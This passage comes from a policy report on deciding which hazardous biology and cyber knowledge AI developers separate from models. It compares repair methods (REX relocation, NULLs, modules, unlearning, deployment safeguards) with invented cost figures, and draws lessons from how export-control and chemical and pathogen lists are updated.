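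The 42.8% for Qwen3.5 also depends on having the copies attached during fine-tuning, which only the developer can do. Somebody who downloads the public version has no copies, so their training is more like the next row of the table, where the score rose to 63.0%. The comparison is not exact, because Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public version again, but it is the nearest guide to what happens after release. REX still beats RMU by 15 points there, although the model has regained about two-thirds of its original advantage over guessing. This was ordinary training, and Jin and colleagues report no test in which somebody deliberately trained the model on the removed papers.

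### What REX does to neighbouring subjects

Jin and colleagues report that removing the copies changes Qwen3.5's general knowledge score by less than 3 points, relative to the model with the copies still in it. Compared with the original model, the cut and cleaned version lost 5.2 points on MMLU, and the loss was very uneven.

| MMLU subjects, Qwen3.5 | Original | REX, after clean-up | REX, after fine-tuning |
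|---|---|---|---|
| Ten biology and health subjects | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% |
| All other subjects | 81.7% | 79.0% | 79.7% |

Scores in biology and health fell by about 20 points on the other two models as well, and fine-tuning restored only part of the loss. These ten subjects include knowledge that students and doctors need, so a developer who uses REX to correct an omission in biology may remove too much. RMU on its own did far less harm to these subjects, on which Intern-S2 scored 85.8% after RMU and 68.2% after REX, but the hazardous knowledge also returned far more completely after RMU.

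Some of this damage probably comes from the text that defined the subject. Jin and colleagues used the collections of papers that accompany WMDP. A narrower collection, which they did not test, might remove less knowledge of ordinary biology.

Authorised users could still have the full model. Reattaching the copies to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its hazardous biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% without further training. On Intern-S2, reattaching them brought the score to only 61.9%, and reaching 78.6% required fine-tuning.

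### How far the choice is still locked in

REX weakens the claim that a developer can't change its list once pretraining ends. The relocation on Qwen3.5 took 273 million tokens of text. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than 30,000 times as many. If a frontier model needed no more text than Qwen3.5 did, moving a subject would cost under $15,000 in computing, for a model whose training run cost $500 million. Nobody has reported trying this on a model that large, and the developer would also have to repeat its post-training with the copies attached, which could cost much more.

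Labelled text may be the scarcer resource. The developer needs a good collection of documents on the omitted subject, the same collection it would have needed to list the subject before training. REX also can't detect that a subject is missing. It would help little with a skill that has no text of its own, such as finding flaws by reading code carefully, because there would be no documents to send to the copies.

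The main reason for doubt is that a model can do badly on WMDP's multiple-choice questions while keeping knowledge that would help someone in a laboratory. Jin and colleagues did not test whether the model could write protocols, troubleshoot or work as an agent, and they did not give it relevant documents. They also compared REX only with other repairs, not with a model trained without the hazardous text, so we can't tell how close it comes to the result a correct list would have produced. Their cyber results look better, with Qwen3.5 at 27.3% after fine-tuning compared with 57.6% originally, but WMDP's cyber questions are an even weaker measure of practical skill.

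The developer of a closed mixture-of-experts model therefore now seems able to partly repair an omission from the list, with some loss of performance in neighbouring fields. The results don't justify leaving a doubtful subject off the list in the hope of moving it later.

### Giving every source its own removable trace

With NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), a method from Ghosal and colleagues, the developer divides the training data into sources before training and can wait until afterward to decide which subjects are hazardous. A source can be a single document, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of documents on similar topics. The model learns from all the sources, but each leaves a trace that the developer can later disable.

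In one test, the researchers trained a model of 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had a backbone of 500 shared units that were always on and a pool of 8,000 other units, called sinks. Each article's title determined which 100 sinks were on when the model trained on that article. Two articles share an average of only 100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks, so millions of articles can use the same pool while any two typically train almost entirely different sinks.

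The separation comes from how often each unit takes part in training, without anyone telling the model where to store each fact. When the model trains on the only article that contains a fact, the update strengthens the fact in both the backbone and the article's sinks. Training on every other article also changes the backbone and partly overwrites the fact there. A given sink is on for only one article in 80, so it suffers far less interference and learns the fact first. Once the sinks predict the fact well, little error remains to correct, and the backbone stops learning it.

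If the fact appears in a hundred articles, each article's sinks are trained on it in only that article, but the backbone is trained on it in all hundred. The repeated updates outweigh the interference, and the fact is stored in the backbone. Disabling one article's sinks then doesn't remove it.

Ghosal and colleagues checked this with fill-in-the-blank questions. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model retained the facts that several articles shared but lost most of those found only in that one. It retained a few of the unshared facts, which a model retrained without the article could also infer. Standard unlearning methods damaged shared and unshared facts at about the same rate.

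This would suit a publisher who asked a developer to delete one article, but it creates a difficulty for hazardous knowledge. If two hundred virology papers describe the same dangerous technique and each is its own source, the technique probably settles in the backbone, and disabling all two hundred traces would leave it there. If the papers are grouped as one source, the technique should stay in that source's sinks, but the developer must set the group's boundary before training. Very fine sources let the developer choose subjects after training, but disabling them may leave widely repeated knowledge in the model.

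Permanent deletion raises another problem. The developer can set a source's sinks to zero, but the sources share the pool. Deleting n randomly assigned sources disables a share of the pool equal to

1 − (1 − 100/8,000)ⁿ

which comes to 72% for a hundred articles and 92% for two hundred. The rest of Wikipedia would lose much of its detail. A closed model avoids this because the developer can leave the sinks in place and refuse to activate the forbidden combinations, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can activate whichever combination they like. Ghosal and colleagues tested the removal of single articles and of one larger group, and not of a subject assembled from many separate articles.

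The larger group was the seven Harry Potter books. The researchers sorted general web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the books as one more cluster. With the books' sinks turned off, the model resisted adversarial prompts and further training on the books about as well as a model never trained on the books. It averaged 56.0% on four tests of general ability, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

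A workable compromise might be to sort science into several thousand narrow clusters and decide later which to disable. A cluster on mirror-image molecules, for example, could exist in a model trained before anyone regarded mirror life as a hazard. But NULLs does not yet offer a way to handle a request that spans several sources, and nobody has tested it on models above 1 billion parameters. Ghosal and colleagues also don't know whether the traces stay separate through post-training.

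### Guarding what cannot be removed

If no repair to the weights is good enough, the developer can fall back on refusals, classifiers and access rules. These are also the sensible first response, because they take days or weeks to put in place and don't prevent a more thorough repair later. However, they leave all the knowledge in the weights.

None of these repairs changes open weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge has a reason to keep the old one. Over-inclusion remains easy to correct after an open release, because the developer can publish the missing module or a model trained further.

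The costs below assume a frontier training run costing $500 million to $1.5 billion, except where the table gives another figure. Most of the delays are rough estimates, because no developer has reported making these repairs on a large commercial model.

| Error | Repair | What the developer does | Cost | Delay | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusion | Switch the module on | Changes the switch and tests the new profile | Testing only | Days | Any weakness in the module, and hazardous material that shares it |
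| Over-inclusion | Train a filtered model further | Trains on the missing text, then repeats post-training | About $2.5 million to $50 million on a $500 million run, plus post-training | Weeks | Possibly a weaker grasp of the subject |
| Omission | Train again | Corrects the list, sorts the data and repeats the run | $500 million to $1.5 billion, or little extra at the next planned run | Months | Any other omissions, and old copies |
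| Omission | Unlearn | Changes the finished weights to suppress the subject | Little computing, plus labelled text | Days to weeks | Most of the knowledge, which later training can restore |
| Omission | Relocate with REX | Moves the subject into new experts and cuts them out | Little computing for the move, plus labelled text and repeated post-training | Weeks | Part of the knowledge, and losses in neighbouring subjects |
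| Omission | Disable traces in a model built with NULLs | Finds the relevant sources and turns off their sinks | Very little, if the sources match the subject | Days | Knowledge that many sources share |
| Omission | Deployment safeguards | Adds refusals, classifiers and access rules | Staff time, retraining of classifiers and some blocked harmless requests | Days to weeks | All the knowledge |
| Omission in released open weights | None | Can only publish a corrected version | Cost of the corrected version | Does not apply | Every copy already downloaded |

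## Calculating how broad the list should be

Wrongly leaving a subject off the list is harder to repair than wrongly including one, which is a reason to include subjects when in doubt. But every entry needs labelled text and testing, and it may take knowledge away from people who need it. To weigh these drawbacks, a developer can calculate an expected cost by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The cost model below is this report's own and uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

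### The cost of each choice for one subject

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the developer will need to withhold the subject during the AI model's life | 0.2 |
| R | Cost of a repair if the subject is in the core | 20 |
| H | Harm from misuse if the subject is in the core | 100 |
| K | Cost of setting up a module, including labels, extra weights and tests | 5 |
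| r | Harm from knowledge that remains when the module is off | 10 |
| F | Cost of building and running a filter | 1 |
| D | Loss to legitimate users if no version has the subject | 30 |
| A | Cost of later training a version for vetted users on the removed text | 8 |

The expected costs are

core: q(R + H) = 0.2 × (20 + 100) = 24

module: K + qr = 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7

filter: F + min(D, A) = 1 + 8 = 9

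The formula uses min(D, A), the smaller of D and A, because a developer who filters can either accept the loss to legitimate users or train a separate version for them. Here the separate version costs less.

Leaving the subject in the core causes no loss unless it turns out to be hazardous, in which case the loss is 120. Filtering causes a loss of 9 either way, because the developer removes the text before knowing whether removal is necessary. A module causes a small loss at the start but lets the developer postpone the decision.

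In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein advises environmental regulators to buy an "option" to prevent a harm later when the harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. K is the price of such an option, and the most a developer should pay for it here is q(R + H − r) = 22. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it can use the option only until release.

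### Break-even points

A module costs less than leaving the subject in the core when K + qr < q(R + H), which means

q > K ÷ (R + H − r) = 5 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.5%

Filtering costs less than a module when F + min(D, A) < K + qr, which means

q > (F + min(D, A) − K) ÷ r = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

With these figures, the developer should leave the subject in the core if q is below 4.5%, filter it out if q is above 40%, and use a module in between. If one expert put q at 10% and another put it at 30%, both would therefore recommend a module.

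The range in which a module is best shrinks when few people have a legitimate use for the subject. If D were 3 instead of 30, filtering would cost 4, which is less than the cost of setting up the module. Filtering would then be better than a module at any value of q, and better than the core when q is above 3.3%. This fits Jerry Wei's view that filtering may suit subjects with few beneficial uses.

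The same method gives a break-even point for harm. A module beats the core when

H > K ÷ q + r − R

At q = 20%, H has to exceed only $15 million. At q = 2%, it has to exceed $240 million.

The result also depends on whose costs are counted, because the developer pays for modules and repairs while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A company that counted only its own costs would leave out H and r. At q = 20%, it would keep the subject in the core, at $4 million, rather than put it in a module, at $5 million, even though the core is the most expensive choice once the harm to others is included.

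### Which estimate matters most

If H changes, r should change too, because the same leftover knowledge does more harm when the subject is more dangerous. The next table keeps r at a tenth of H and leaves the other costs unchanged. Each cell gives the cheapest choice and its expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Chance of needing to withhold the subject (q) | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
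| 1% | Core, 0.3 | Core, 1.2 | Module, 6 |
| 5% | Core, 1.5 | Module, 5.5 | Filter, 9 |
| 20% | Module, 5.2 | Module, 7 | Filter, 9 |
| 50% | Module, 5.5 | Filter, 9 | Filter, 9 |

Both q and H affect the answer, but H is usually harder to estimate. Experts might disagree about q by a factor of five or ten, while their estimates of H could differ by a factor of a thousand.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer might estimate the additional harm from cyberattacks due to AI. For each kind of attack, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. The developer then adds up the results. The paper's central estimate is $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if everyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through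 a public interface.

That figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime already does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result is proportional to this estimate, so the interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and call the calculation a first pass. They also leave out how AI benefits defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other mass attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders offset three-quarters of that part, the total falls to $30.7 billion.

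A developer can't use the total as H, because separating one subject would prevent only part of the harm. In the cost model, H = $100 million would mean preventing about 0.15% of one year's total. It is unknown whether a cyber module could prevent 0.1% or 10%, a hundredfold range that is much wider than the tenfold range for the damage cybercrime already does.

By this calculation, to bring the additional harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. The invented figure for r, 10% of H, assumes much weaker protection.

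A single estimate hides much of this uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine attack scenarios as networks of linked probabilities and draws many random samples from them. A developer who did this for H would get a range and could see which inputs widen it most. For biology, however, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the number of attacks or the harm from each, so they gave no figure for either.

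Break-even analysis is useful in such cases. When US government agencies can't put a value on a benefit, they use it to work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein (2013) says in *Nonquantifiable* that it works best when the agency can identify an upper or lower bound on the benefit. Experts who can't estimate the harm from a subject may still agree that it exceeds $15 million, which is enough to justify a module at q = 20%.

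### How much the case for filtering depends on r

The calculation assumes that filtering leaves no hazardous knowledge behind, but the published experiments give little support for this. GRAM and filtering left about the same amount when every document had a label, and filtering left more when half the labels were missing. If leftover knowledge adds the same qr to both choices, the total is 5 + qr for the module and 9 + qr for the filter. The module's total is then lower at every value of q, so there is no longer a break-even point at 40%.

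Filtering still has an advantage that those experiments didn't measure. With a module, the developer still holds the hazardous knowledge, which somebody could steal or a vetted user could abuse. But a developer who filters and then trains a separate version for vetted users faces the same dangers. Filtering removes them only if no version is trained on the subject, which costs F + D = 31 here. If q is 20% and r is a tenth of H, leaving the subject out of every version is better than using a module only if H exceeds $1.3 billion.

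Removing a subject from every version is therefore easiest to justify when the harm could be extreme or hardly anyone needs the knowledge. For most other subjects, a module is the better choice if the method works as well in large models as it has in small ones.

### The chance that a new category arrives

So far, the developer has known which subject to consider. The list also needs to cope with hazards that nobody has named yet. Suppose new categories arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and the list has to last T years. Divide that time into n short periods, each with a chance of λT/n that a category arrives. The chance that none arrives is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the periods get shorter. Therefore

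chance of at least one new category = 1 − exp(−λT)

Rates estimated from developers' safety frameworks ranged from 0.5 to 1.7 changes a year. A list for Claude 3 Opus would have had to last 29 months, so T = 2.42. The chance of at least one change in that time is 70% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. Even over a single year, it is 39% at the lower rate. Changes often come in clusters, because one revision of a framework can contain several. For the same average rate, clustering makes the chance of at least one change somewhat lower than the formula suggests.

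A new category of hazard is not an omission if an existing entry already covers it. If broader entries covered half of all new categories, the chance of at least one omission at the lower rate would fall from 70% to 1 − exp(−0.5 × 0.5 × 2.42) = 45%.

The formula also helps to put a value on breadth. At a rate of 0.5 new hazards a year, a developer should expect about 1.2 in 29 months, and the broader entries would catch half of these, or about 0.6. Each hazard caught saves R + H − r = $110 million, so the extra breadth is worth up to about $66 million. The true value is lower, because a hazard that emerges late in a model's life has less time to do harm. If the broader entries would cost legitimate users more than the extra breadth is worth, the developer should keep the entries narrow and rely on safeguards after training.

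A longer service life also raises q for subjects the developer has already considered. If the 20% chance applies to 29 months, the same yearly risk gives 28% over 43 months and 60% over ten years, a plausible life for an open-weight model.

### Catastrophes and linked errors

An average doesn't show how much of it comes from a very unlikely event. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that misuse of a subject would do $50 million of harm and a 0.1% chance that it would do $50 billion. The average is about $100 million, the figure used for H above, and half of it comes from the unlikely case. If the chance of the worse outcome were 1%, the average would be about $550 million, but nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance of an event that has never happened.

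Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examines a more extreme form of this problem, in which existing knowledge can't place narrow enough limits on the possible damage. The probability of very large losses may then fall so slowly that those losses dominate the calculation. How far this applies depends on the shape of the distribution and on how strongly people want to avoid the worst outcomes, so it doesn't justify spending any amount on any imaginable disaster. Sunstein treats catastrophic risks separately from irreversible ones and recommends special precautions against the worst cases. A developer could similarly ask experts to name the few subjects that might contribute to a catastrophe, use judgement to decide whether to separate those, and use expected costs for the rest.

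Errors in the list may also be linked. Take ten subjects in the core, each with q = 0.2. Their total expected cost is $240 million. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten turn out to be hazardous is about one in ten million. But if one advance in AI would make all of them dangerous together, there is a 20% chance of losing $1.2 billion at once. The expected cost is the same, yet the second case is much worse for a company or a government that has to respond. (One retraining run could repair all ten omissions, which would reduce the bill slightly.)

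The value of listing one subject can also depend on which others are listed. Anterola and colleagues add up attack pathways as if they were separate, although one may be a step towards another, as when stolen passwords are used in a ransomware attack. They recommend replacing the sum with a diagram of how the steps depend on one another.

Suppose an attack needs two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and separating the relevant subject lowers a step's chance to 10%. Separating one subject reduces the chance of a successful attack from 25% to 5%, and separating both reduces it to 1%. When an attack needs every step, the developer can therefore list just the subject that is easiest to separate. If the two steps are instead alternative routes and either is enough, the chance starts at 75% and falls to 55% with one subject separated and 19% with both, so listing only one achieves much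 less than listing both.

### Subjects that cannot be separated

Entanglement makes r larger, because a module that holds only part of a subject leaves the rest in the core. At q = 20%, a module still comes out ahead in the formula as long as r is below 95, so it could leave nearly all the harm in place and still appear worthwhile. This is misleading, because the developer would then probably need to repair the core as well. A weak module could also add harm if the developer relaxed its classifiers, believing the subject was gone. The developer should therefore estimate r from a paired test before using the formula.

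The cost model also leaves out the value of ordinary knowledge lost along with the hazardous part. It assumes the module stays on until the developer needs to withhold the subject. If the developer keeps the module off from the first day, people without special access lose the ordinary knowledge in it too. With the original figures, the core would be the cheaper choice if that loss exceeded $17 million.

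### Broad modules, narrow modules and later division

In one example, a field has five known subjects, each with a 20% chance of needing to be withheld, and there is a 10% chance that an unforeseen hazard will appear in the field. The developer could build one module for the whole field, build five narrow ones, or build the broad module and divide it only if a hazard appears.

The table below again uses invented figures and treats these hazards as independent. Switching off the whole field costs legitimate users $30 million, and dividing it costs the developer $10 million. Each module costs $5 million to set up. The leftover harm for each hazard is $10 million with the broad module and $12 million with narrower ones, to allow for leakage that grows with the number of modules.

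| Expected cost, $ million | One broad module | Five narrow modules | Broad module, divided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Leftover knowledge | 11 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Lost ordinary use | 21.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividing the module | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Unforeseen hazard in the core | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 37.2 | 49 | 25.3 |

The chance that at least one hazard appears is 1 − 0.8⁵ × 0.9 = 71%, which is why the broad module has a large expected loss of ordinary use. Without the unforeseen hazard, one broad module and five narrow ones would cost nearly the same, $35.2 million and $37 million. Narrow modules become cheaper than an undivided broad one if losing the whole field would cost users more than about $47 million, or if each narrow module costs less than about $2.6 million to set up.

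GRAM's experiments give some idea of what set-up involves. In the main test on real text, each module was a tenth as wide as the core's MLP, so twenty modules would triple the stored MLP weights, though a module that is off adds no computing. In the experiment with missing labels, each module was only 1.25% as wide as the ordinary MLP, so twenty would add only a quarter to those weights. In the main test, Roland and colleagues also repeated text on the listed subjects three or four times, in place of some general text. They now think a better way of combining updates makes this repetition unnecessary.

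Testing may be a greater obstacle than storage. Four modules give 16 capability profiles, but twenty give 2²⁰, or more than a million. A developer couldn't test them all, so it would have to offer customers a small number of approved combinations.

Leakage seems manageable on the evidence so far. It rose modestly when GRAM went from 4 to 20 story topics, with less text for each. In NULLs, different sources share some of their removable units, and Ghosal and colleagues found that more sharing left slightly more of a source's knowledge behind after removal. Giving each source more units at the same degree of sharing helped the model learn more and didn't consistently make removal worse. So narrow modules need enough text and weights of their own, but these experiments don't show how much leakage to expect from twenty overlapping scientific subjects.

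Dividing a broad module later has the lowest total in the table, but nobody has shown that it works. A trained GRAM module has only one switch, so the developer would have to label the original text more finely and train new modules or adapters on the parts. NULLs allows a finer choice after training, but only among sources that the developer defined beforehand. The relocation method of Jin and colleagues might be another way to divide a module, but they moved knowledge out of a model's ordinary experts and did not try this.

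Even so, the developer risks little by planning to divide a module later. If every attempt to divide it failed, the developer would keep the whole field switched off, and the expected cost would rise to about $44 million, still below the $49 million for five narrow modules. A broad outer boundary is therefore attractive for specialised biology, provided the developer keeps the text and records of where each document came from. It suits computer security much less, because nearly every programmer uses ordinary knowledge from that field, and switching it all off would probably cost far more than $47 million. Narrow modules are the better choice for computer security, although they will miss more of the new hazards.

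## How export-control lists are kept up to date

Governments have kept lists of hazardous goods and technology for decades, and those lists also fall behind as new hazards appear. Their history shows how long updates take and which procedures speed them up. An export-control list names goods, software and technology that a company may not send abroad without a government licence. Listing an item rarely bans its export, because officials consider the buyer and the intended use before they grant or refuse a licence.

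Many national lists draw on shared lists that four groups of countries maintain. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles.

### The yearly cycle of the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe. Companies can suggest changes to its lists, but only member states can propose them. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the procedure as it worked in about 2012:

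1. **Proposal.** In early March, a state submits the current wording, the wording it wants and a technical justification. It also states whether non-members sell the item and suggests a date for reviewing the change.
2. **Expert talks.** Specialists from the member states meet for two weeks in June to discuss about 60 proposals. Working groups negotiate over the summer, and the specialists meet again in the autumn.
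3. **Consensus.** The changes they agree on go to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually in December. A single state can block a change. A blocked proposal can return the next year, but by custom its sponsor has to rewrite it after three years.
4. **National law.** The members then change their own rules. This takes no time in countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly and almost a year in some others. Expertise France, a French government agency, points out that EU texts need translating into 24 languages.

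Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement judge a proposal by whether the item matters for military capability, whether non-members already supply it, whether states can control it in practice and whether another group already lists it. A state that wants an item removed usually argues that it no longer meets one of these criteria. In December 2025, for example, members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems because they no longer saw any military significance in them, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

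Entries also need a clear, measurable specification, which can go out of date quickly. CoCom, the Western countries' Cold War export-control body, defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance". This figure was invented for the purpose and manufacturers had no other use for it, so they had to take new measurements to find out whether the rule applied. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, inherited the definition. In the 1990s, a change took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and computers were likely to double in performance in that time, so negotiators had to guess where to set the limit. Later, people could link many ordinary computers into a powerful one, which undermined controls on single machines.

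### Russian vetoes and parallel lists

Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The peace research institute SIPRI reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls of their own. Members continued less contested work, updating entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment at the December 2025 Plenary.

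The European Commission (2025) likewise blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes agreed in 2024. In May 2025, EU member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, and the EU added to its own list controls that Wassenaar had never formally adopted. The EU did so again in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That update included equipment for making the most advanced chips.

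The United States did something similar in September 2024, when it introduced controls on quantum computers and other technologies. It let companies export many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to follow. Parallel lists are quicker because nobody can veto them, but a buyer can still buy from a supplier in a country that has not adopted the control.

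### The American search for emerging technologies

The United States has also tried to list technologies before they mature, which is close to what the author of a hazard taxonomy has to do. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, signed on 13 August 2018, requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread.

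On 19 November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers these controls, published 14 candidate categories and asked for comments:

- biotechnology
- AI and machine learning
- positioning, navigation and timing
- microprocessors
- advanced computing
- data analytics
- quantum information and sensing
- logistics
- additive manufacturing (3D printing)
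- robotics
- brain-computer interfaces
- hypersonics
- advanced materials
- advanced surveillance

Most of the categories the Bureau proposed were whole fields. The AI category alone included computer vision and speech processing, but the controls that followed were far narrower. In January 2020 the Bureau listed one kind of software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in aerial and satellite images. In October 2020 it added six items that Wassenaar had already agreed on, including certain digital forensics tools. In October 2021, nearly three years after proposing biotechnology as a category, it added software for machines that assemble and synthesise DNA.

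In June 2021 a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticized this as too slow and concluded that the Commerce Department had failed to carry out its responsibilities under the Act. The department replied that it had issued four rules on emerging technologies and was preparing more. In May 2022 the Bureau stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", a distinction that had caused delay without changing what a control would do.

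Some of the delay had a purpose. The Act requires public comment, and a control on all of machine learning would have badly harmed American research. The Bureau could also start with narrow entries because it could add others at any time. A developer can choose which knowledge to separate only once per training run, so it has more reason to start with a broad list.

### Two lists of chemicals and pathogens

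The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. The schedules did not change for 22 years and omitted the Novichok nerve agents, although a former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union had developed them.

On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention that October, and Russia made a proposal of its own. The Convention's members adopted changes based on both proposals on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, after the treaty's 180-day waiting period.

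Novichok weapons were illegal even before the schedules listed Novichok agents, because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. The definition covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use for prohibited ends, whether or not a schedule names it. The gap in the schedules did mean that governments and inspectors lacked routine information about these agents.

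A 2002 law requires the US health and agriculture departments to review and republish the list of select agents every two years, or more often if necessary. Officials invited comments for one such review in March 2020, and the resulting rules took effect in January 2025. Among other changes, the rules removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock. Researchers who wanted to study those species therefore waited almost five years for the review to correct an unnecessary listing.

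Officials can act much faster when they consider a hazard urgent. In November 2021, during that same review, the health department added certain laboratory hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 to the list with immediate effect, and took comments afterwards. Laboratories can ask officials to exempt a weakened strain, which narrows an over-broad entry without removing the organism from the list.

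### Controls on AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of advanced closed AI models to the United States' export-control list. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models that met the threshold but were less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to the Bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

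The second exemption would have kept part of the boundary up to date automatically, because more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. The fixed number had the same weakness as the old measure for computers, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. It also didn't reflect what a model had learned, so two models trained with equal compute would have faced the same control even if only one had been trained on virology. Yet one of the Bureau's reasons for the rule was the danger that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons.

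Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal took much longer. The Bureau submitted a rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, a rule mainly about chips and remote access to them removed the entry for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

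In the meantime, the department had applied export controls to particular models without adding a general entry to the list. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said the order's scope forced it to disable both models for everyone.

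Fortune reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly. Anthropic had agreed to take steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

The legal basis is hard to assess because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, the Bureau had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it does not receive an export. An order against remote use of a model is hard to reconcile with that position. The episode shows that a government can restrict a finished model within hours, but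 this order also cut off every legitimate user for 18 days.

### How long the changes took

The table counts complete months, except in the last row. The starting points differ, so it does not rank the lists by efficiency.

| Change | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar's 2022 decisions enter US rules | Plenary, 1 December 2022 | Rule, 18 October 2023 | 10 months |
| Wassenaar's 2025 decisions enter the EU list | Plenary, 4 December 2025 | Update announced, 14 September 2026 | 9 months |
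| First control the US adopted alone after its call for emerging technologies | Notice, 19 November 2018 | Image-analysis software listed, 6 January 2020 | 13 months |
| DNA synthesis software joins the US list | Same notice | Rule, 5 October 2021 | 34 months |
| Novichok agents join the chemical schedules | Salisbury poisoning, 4 March 2018 | In force, 7 June 2020 | 27 months |
| Two-yearly review of US select agents | Call for comments, March 2020 | In force, January 2025 | 58 months |
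| Model weights leave the US list | Rescission announced, 13 May 2025 | Entry removed, 19 November 2026 | 18 months |
| US order against two Anthropic models | Order, 12 June 2026 | Order lifted, 30 June 2026 | 18 days |

The date in the first row comes from the Federal Register notice that Visual Compliance (2023) quotes. The Wassenaar rows start at the Plenary, so they leave out the months of negotiation before it. If a state followed the usual timetable and made its proposal in March 2022, the whole process took about 19 months in the United States.

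These delays affect developers who copy an official list. Suppose scientists recognise a hazard in April 2022, just after the deadline for proposals. A state proposes an entry in March 2023, and the entry reaches US rules 19 months later, in October 2024. A developer who copied the official list in September 2024 would miss the entry. If the developer used that copy for 29 months, as long as a list for Claude 3 Opus would have had to last, it would omit the hazard until February 2027, almost five years after scientists recognised it.

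An AI developer can decide much faster than export-control bodies that need 42 governments to agree. Official lists are therefore useful as a minimum, and the developer should add the hazards that governments are still discussing.

### Devices that keep a list current

Scheduled reviews ensure that somebody checks the list even when no incident has drawn attention to it. The select-agent review shows that a legal deadline does not guarantee a prompt result. Wassenaar's yearly cycle works better because the proposals, expert meetings and final decision are each scheduled.

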